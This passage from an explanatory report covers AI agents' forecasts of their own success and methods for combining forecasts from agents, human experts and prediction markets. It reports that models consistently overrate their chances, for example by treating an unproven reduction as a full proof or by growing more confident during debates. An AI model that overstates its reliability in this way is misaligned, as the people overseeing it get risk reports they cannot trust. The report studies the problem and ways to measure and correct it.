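| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time, and 0.093 by stating its actual success rate of 10.3%. It tended to succeed more often when its forecasts were higher (AUROC 0.714), but with only nine successes, a rough 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.52 to 0.91. Some problems were also related, and one argument resolved three of them.

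The gap may be partly due to the model choosing its own problems. If its estimates contain large errors, the problems it rates most highly will include many that it has overrated. The gap is still a calibration failure, because a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated even if it picks cases by their forecasts. A company should expect the same overrating when an agent proposes its own projects. The success rate also depends on how much effort the model put into each conjecture, which the researchers did not fix in advance.

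According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as if it were a full proof. For the conjecture it rated at 90%, it reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues may have made a similar mistake by trusting a patch because it looked right.

#### Debates

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must average 50%, so researchers can detect overconfidence without deciding who won. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 three-round debates among ten models and, after every speech, privately asked each side to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%.

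Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling that last result logically impossible. Neither model had seen its opponent's latest speech when it answered, so two sensible debaters with different information could both be optimistic in a particular debate. The averages are the real evidence, because sensible debaters could not both be optimistic on average over many debates.

The models were still overconfident when they debated copies of themselves. Their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, although they had been told that their opponent was equally capable. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50% and rose to 57.1%. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chance of winning at 65% on average, so people are overconfident too, but the debaters' answers varied far more than the models' did.

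#### Forecasts made during a task

Agents' forecasts don't reliably improve once they start work, even though they have more information. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than at the first step.

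Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The actual success rate was 27%. But the estimates fell by about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. The average must therefore have been about right at some point between halfway and three quarters, even though the forecasts gave almost no indication of which runs would fail.

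The studies' results may differ because of who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the work so far to a separate agent built on the same model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it, which would fit both results. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

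#### What reduces the overconfidence

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, asking a reviewer to look for bugs, rather than whether a patch was correct, reduced overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The instruction lowered the GPT model's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so a coordinator could have got the same benefit by lowering all its estimates afterwards. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more on bad patches, but those differences could have been due to chance. Reviews that looked for bugs cost about twice as much.

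Showing a model its own results has mixed effects. In their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that each model would fail half of them. After eight contracts, some models had become less overconfident, but on average every model still gave itself a better than even chance of success. Training on a proper score has a clearer effect. In Hathidara's experiments, it greatly reduced calibration error and helped the agent recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail.

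The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate several aspects of a task, including the effort it would take. Treated as forecasts of success, the effort ratings had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution on average, ahead of stated confidence. A company could therefore ask a coding agent how much effort a migration will take and use past results to convert the answer into a probability of failure.

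### Do newer models know themselves better?

The evidence is mixed on whether larger or more capable models are better calibrated. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident on the short Python tasks, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models. *Beyond Confidence* found that larger models had smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy on standard tasks.

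The gap between a model's forecasts and its actual success can shrink without the forecasts becoming lower. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports three models' forecasts of their own success on command-line tasks. Two were small models with about nine billion parameters, and the third, GLM-5.2, was much more capable. The table shows the results on two sets of tasks. A model's average forecast is approximately its actual success rate plus its overconfidence.

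| Model | Easier tasks: actual success | Overconfidence | Implied forecast | Harder tasks: actual success | Overconfidence | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% | 22% | 41 points | 63% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% | 32% | 24 points | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% | 62% | 15 points | 77% |

Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of work. On the easier tasks, its average forecast was only about 3 points lower than Qwen's, but it succeeded 13 points more often, so the gap between forecast and success rate narrowed mostly because it did the tasks better. In one case, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

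All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks, so they could partly tell which tasks were harder, but they didn't lower them enough. Even GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 on the easier tasks was slightly worse than the score it would have got by always forecasting 73%, its average success rate.

This makes it risky to extend a model's good record on routine work to harder work. A model that solves 95% of its tasks can't be overconfident by more than 5 points on average, but the gap may reappear when people give it tasks it usually fails. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was a leading model in the summer of 2026, and its forecasts on open conjectures were still about 51 points too high. (This doesn't show that newer models are getting worse, since earlier models did not attempt the same problems.)

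### Does forecasting skill carry over?

None of these studies had the same models forecast both world events and their own success, which would allow a direct comparison of calibration on the two. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both kinds of research, but under different conditions and measures. Its Brier score on Kalshi questions was 0.227. When it reviewed patches, its forecasts averaged 34 percentage points too high, which alone adds at least 0.12 to a Brier score.

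Forecasting skill may not fully carry over to an agent's report of its own risk. Such a report is a conditional forecast, because it concerns what will happen if the company runs the plan. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

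Alexander also says that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, though some experts dispute that this is a special problem. If he is right, this error is the opposite of the one in risk reports, where current AI systems overestimate how well they will do. A coordinator therefore can't assume that the same correction will work for both.

A model's predictions about itself may also reflect how AI assistants behave in general, rather than anything specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in various tests. Leading models' predictions were not detectably better than small models', and they fit the small models' behavior about as well as the leading models' own. The study covered habits of behavior, not success at tasks, but it suggests that a coding agent's forecast may describe what a typical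 model could do with the migration.

Past results may be a better guide to whether an agent has succeeded than its stated confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used the outcomes of earlier tasks to estimate whether an agent had succeeded at a new one. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where failed attempts often look successful, these estimates had an average AUROC of 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.72 for the agents' stated confidence.

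## Combining forecasts from different kinds of forecaster

The company can combine its three forecasts for the migration instead of choosing one. It can average them, or give more weight to forecasters with better records, as the reputation rules described earlier do. But a plain average is hard to improve on unless the forecasters differ a lot in skill.

Suppose two forecasters' errors are independent and average zero. The first forecaster's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 10 percentage points, and the second's is 12. A plain average of their forecasts has a typical error of 7.8 points. The best weights, which are inversely proportional to each forecaster's mean squared error, only reduce this to 7.7 points. If the true risk is around 20%, the company would need roughly 5,000 migrations to establish which forecaster is better, at the significance level and power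 used earlier.

If the second forecaster is typically 20 points off, the plain average is 11.2 points off, which is worse than using the first forecaster alone. The best weights reduce the error to 8.9 points. About 240 migrations are enough to tell the two forecasters apart.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

If n forecasters each have a mean squared error of σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error of their average is

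σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose the company asks twelve agents about a migration. Ten run on the same model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The other two each run on a different model, and their errors are independent of all the others. Each agent's forecast is typically off by 10 points.

| What the company uses | Typical error |
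|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 points |
| Average of the ten that share a model | 9.1 points |
| Average of all twelve | 7.6 points |
| Average of the two others | 7.1 points |
| The ten counted as one forecaster, averaged with the two others | 5.6 points |

The ten agents together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Averaging all twelve forecasts is worse than averaging only the other two, because it gives five sixths of the weight to what is nearly a single opinion. Counting the ten as one forecaster is almost as good as the best possible weighting, and would do no worse than averaging all twelve even if the other two agents were typically 15 points off.

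The company can't see any of this in the agents' individual scores. All twelve have the same expected Brier loss, so weights based on individual records would give close to a plain average. Correlating the agents' errors against outcomes is also misleading, because a surprising outcome gives every agent a large error at once. At a true risk of 20%, even two independent agents would show a correlation of 0.94. The company learns more from how much the reports differ. In the example, two agents that share a model typically differ by 6 points, and any other pair by 14. Close agreement could also mean that both agents are accurate, so it helps to know which model each one uses.

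Agents built on different models can still share errors if they use the same sources. If several of them copy a market price, as Good Judgment suspects some leading systems do, averaging them with the market mostly counts the market again. Some developers deliberately seek variety. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, nostreambot, the best open-source bot in its spring 2026 tournament, pools several leading models, including xAI's Grok, which has a low correlation with the rest.

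Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose weighting each forecaster by their *contribution*, which is how much worse the group's average forecast would have scored without that person. They drop anyone whose contribution is negative. In a test with 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this method beat both a plain average and an average weighted by individual accuracy.

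In the example with twelve agents, each of the ten that share a model has a slightly negative expected contribution, although it is as accurate as each of the other two. Removing any one of them improves the average because the ten together have too much weight. With a long enough record, the method would drop all ten. That would lower the typical error from 7.6 to 7.1 points, but the company could lower it to 5.6 by merging the ten into one forecaster before averaging.

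### Weighting experts with Cooke's model

Roger Cooke's *classical model* is the best-known scheme for weighting human experts by their scores. The coordinator asks each expert for low, middle and high estimates of some quantity, such as the hours of downtime after a failed migration. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the low estimate, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Experts also answer test questions, often about ten, whose answers the coordinator knows or will soon learn.

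The coordinator uses the test questions to give each expert two scores. For calibration, the coordinator counts how many true answers fell into each of the four ranges set by the expert's estimates, then computes the probability that a calibrated expert's counts would differ from the expected counts by at least as much. The informativeness score measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are compared with a wide background range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

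Small differences in test performance can change the weights a lot. Suppose an expert is tested on ten questions. If all the true answers fall within her low-to-high ranges, half above her middle estimates and half below, her calibration score is 0.55. If four fall outside, two on each side, the score is about 0.10. If six fall outside, three on each side, it is 0.002. Informativeness usually varies much less, so one or two experts can end up with nearly all the weight.

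In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 studies. They repeatedly set the experts' weights using 80% of a study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights gave a higher product of calibration and informativeness than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

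Performance weights beat equal weights on the held-out questions because they produced forecasts that were about twice as informative, but those forecasts were less well calibrated. A company that wants a reliable upper limit on its downtime might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Robert Clemen had objected in 2008 that much of the earlier evidence came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. When he held out one question at a time, he found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the expert's weight for that question. Holding out a larger share of the questions reduces this bias. But even the 2017 test covers only questions with known answers, and Cooke's weights could work less well on the questions people hire experts to answer, which usually can't be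 resolved quickly. Cooke's model also scores each expert separately, so it doesn't correct for errors that experts share.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Averaging forecasts can worsen calibration even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 20% of migrations fail and two reviewers look at different evidence. Each raises an alarm for 80% of the migrations that will fail and 20% of those that will work. A reviewer who sees only her own evidence should forecast a 50% chance of failure after an alarm and 5.9% otherwise.

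| Reviewers' forecasts | Share of migrations | Average forecast | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 16% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% and 5.9% | 32% | 28% | 20% |
| 5.9% and 5.9% | 52% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

When both reviewers raise an alarm, each has evidence that the other lacks, and the combined evidence justifies more confidence than either has alone. Averaging their forecasts doesn't add that confidence. It lowers the Brier loss from 0.118 for one reviewer to 0.102, but the right combination would lower it to 0.085. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

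The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which moves the average r away from 50% with the formula

rᵃ / [rᵃ + (1 − r)ᵃ],

where a is greater than 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a second justification for it. Forecasts can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end mostly pull the average toward the middle. If nine forecasters say 1% and the tenth carelessly says 50%, the average is 5.9%. The median is still 1%, so taking the median avoids this second problem but not the first.

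But the usual formula can be wrong for risk reports, because it assumes that 50% is the natural starting point. In the table, it leaves the 50% average unchanged when the actual rate is 80%. With a = 2, it turns the 28% into 13%, when the actual rate is 20%. A better method starts from the overall failure rate:

1. Convert each forecast and the overall failure rate to log odds, ln(r/(1 − r)).
2. Average the forecasters' log odds and subtract the log odds of the overall failure rate.
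3. Multiply the difference by the number of forecasters and add the log odds of the overall failure rate back.

This gives exactly 80%, 20% and 1.5%. It works because the reviewers' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. If the reviewers had identical evidence, the multiplier should be 1, and most real groups fall somewhere between identical and independent evidence. Extremizing the average of ten copies of one model could therefore turn a shared mistake into near-certainty. Extremizing also assumes that the forecasts were already calibrated, which coding agents' forecasts of their own success usually aren't.

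### Polls and markets

A prediction market is another way to weight forecasters, since people who bet more move the price more. The Good Judgment Project compared markets with polls by randomly assigning forecasters to one or the other. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues report on more than 2,400 volunteers who forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some traded in a market that ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and the project ranked them by Brier score.

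The market price was more accurate than a plain average of the polls in both seasons. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. A plain average therefore left useful information unused, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the performance weights from the effects of teamwork, recency weights and recalibration.

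### People and machines together

From 2018, IARPA, which had sponsored the Good Judgment Project's tournament, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test systems that combine people with statistical models. One entrant, SAGE, showed its users machine forecasts and pooled them with the users' own. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* that over eight months, with 1,085 users and 398 questions, the hybrid system was more accurate than a human-only baseline. Skilled forecasters also did better when they could see machine forecasts than when they saw only historical data.

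In *Quantifying Machine Influence over Human Forecasters* (2020), however, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues found that people rarely relied on machine forecasts, and tended to choose those that agreed with what they already believed. Only the best forecasters relied on the models when the models were likely to be right. A coordinator may therefore gain more by combining the forecasts itself than by showing one forecaster the other's answer.

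#### FutureEval

FutureEval is Metaculus's series of tournaments between AI bots and professional forecasters. It compares two pooled forecasts with the *head-to-head score*. For a yes-or-no question, this is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened).

This is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative average means the professionals did better.

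In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the bots 297 scored questions and randomly selected 99 of them for ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records and clear explanations. The bot team was the ten bots with the highest total scores on the other 198 questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and an average of their distributions on numerical ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

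The bots' team scored −1.25 against the professionals (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. Given how much scores varied between questions, detecting a true gap of 1.25 would take about 1,300 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead had fallen to 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935). Neither the 1.25 gap nor the 0.26 gap shows which team is better, or that the two are exactly equal.

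The size of the bots' team made a clearer difference. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, roughly what a team would score if it always gave the actual outcome 53% when the professionals gave it 60%. Leaving out weak forecasters therefore helped a good deal, but small teams scored too similarly to justify fine-tuning the weights among the best bots. Shared errors may also have held back the largest teams, since 65 of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and used the same prompt with different models.

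The spring tournament kept people's and bots' forecasts separate, so it doesn't show how accurate they would be combined. It gives some reason to try combining them, since averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate teams whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would reduce mean squared error by a fifth. The teams may also have different strengths. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

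### What happens when forecasters talk

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast better in teams, and the FutureEval professionals could also talk to one another. Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether discussion also helps language models in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*. They had agents answer a question using different methods, such as writing a program or searching the web. A second set of agents then argued for the competing answers, rated the arguments, and voted again with a revised confidence. With GPT-3.5, this gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the alternatives on four of six tasks.

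However, discussion had a higher Brier loss than a simpler method, voting among six separate answers, on four of the six question sets. On a set of science questions, for example, discussion lowered the ECE from 0.053 to 0.035 but raised the Brier loss from 0.094 to 0.129. The answers must have been less accurate, or the confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The method also did poorly in a later test. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) used five sets of questions to compare groups of agents that answered independently with groups that communicated in four different ways, including debates and chains. The 2024 method had an average ECE of 0.23, compared with 0.18 when the group's confidence was the share of agents behind the winning answer.

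The share of agents voting for an answer underestimated its chance of being right in one setting and overestimated it in another. When agents solved school mathematics problems independently, those that were wrong tended to give different wrong answers, so an answer with a modest majority was right more often than its vote share. An average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious in the same way. When agents passed answers along a chain on questions about common misconceptions, they often converged on the same wrong answer, and vote share overstated the reliability of a large majority. A coordinator that sees eight of ten agents agree therefore needs to know whether they agreed before or after they talked. Huang and colleagues propose a calibration method that compares each group's answers with the answers the same agents gave independently.

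Discussion can also raise agents' confidence more when they reach a wrong answer than when they reach the right one. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by about 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Groups that were wrong finished nearly 90% confident.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses Murphy's decomposition to examine how different forms of coordination affect forecasts. It tests five arrangements of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 100 Polymarket questions, with web search off.

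| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, pooled | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| A planner with three specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Three agents that read and criticize one another | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
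| Three agents that revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

Making the agents agree gave the worst score and cost as much as pooling independent forecasts. Nearly three quarters of the difference in score between the two came from a loss of resolution, which recalibration can't fix. But no difference between arrangements was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced agreement does worse. None of the arrangements beat the market price, which scored 0.152.

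These results don't necessarily conflict with the benefits of teamwork among people. People on a team can bring evidence the others haven't seen, while agents with the same model and tools have less to tell one another. None of these studies tested that explanation directly. A coordinator that allows discussion can protect itself by recording every agent's forecast beforehand.

### When to recalibrate each forecaster first

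The coding agent understates risk, and the engineer may overstate it. The company could correct each one's forecasts before averaging them, or average first and correct the result. If everyone forecasts every job and each correction only adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, the two methods give the same answer.

Correcting each forecaster separately helps when the mix of forecasters changes. If the agent's forecasts are 15 points too low and the engineer's are 15 points too high, their average is right, but when the engineer is away the company has only the agent's forecast, which is 15 points too low. Separate corrections also help when one forecaster is much more extreme than another. Suppose the second reviewer in the earlier example reports 90% and 1% instead of 50% and 5.9%. If only one reviewer raises an alarm, the average is 26% if it was the first and 48% if it was the second,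 although the risk is 20% in both cases.

If the company plans to weight forecasters by their scores, it should usually correct their forecasts first, so that a forecaster like B, whose forecasts are useful but too extreme, keeps some influence.

Whether the data are sufficient depends mostly on the size of the error. Suppose a forecaster is off by b on average and a share f of the jobs fail. Estimating the error from n outcomes adds about f(1 − f)/n to the mean squared error, while correcting it removes b². The correction breaks even at about

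n = f(1 − f)/b².

With a failure rate of 20%, correcting forecasts by a single shift starts to help after 7 outcomes if the error is 15 points, 64 if it is 5 points, and 400 if it is 2 points. A clear benefit takes several times as many outcomes, and so does fitting a curve instead of a single shift.

This usually favors separate corrections for AI systems, because a company can run a model on hundreds of old tasks with known outcomes. In the study by Huang and colleagues, standard corrections fitted to past answers lowered the ECE of the vote share from 0.18 to between 0.07 and 0.08. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, most winning bots in its tournaments also pool several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme values. Bot makers disagree about whether extremizing helps.

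A human expert may have answered only ten comparable questions. Unless her errors are very large, the company would do better to apply the same correction to all its experts, or no correction, than to fit one to her record.
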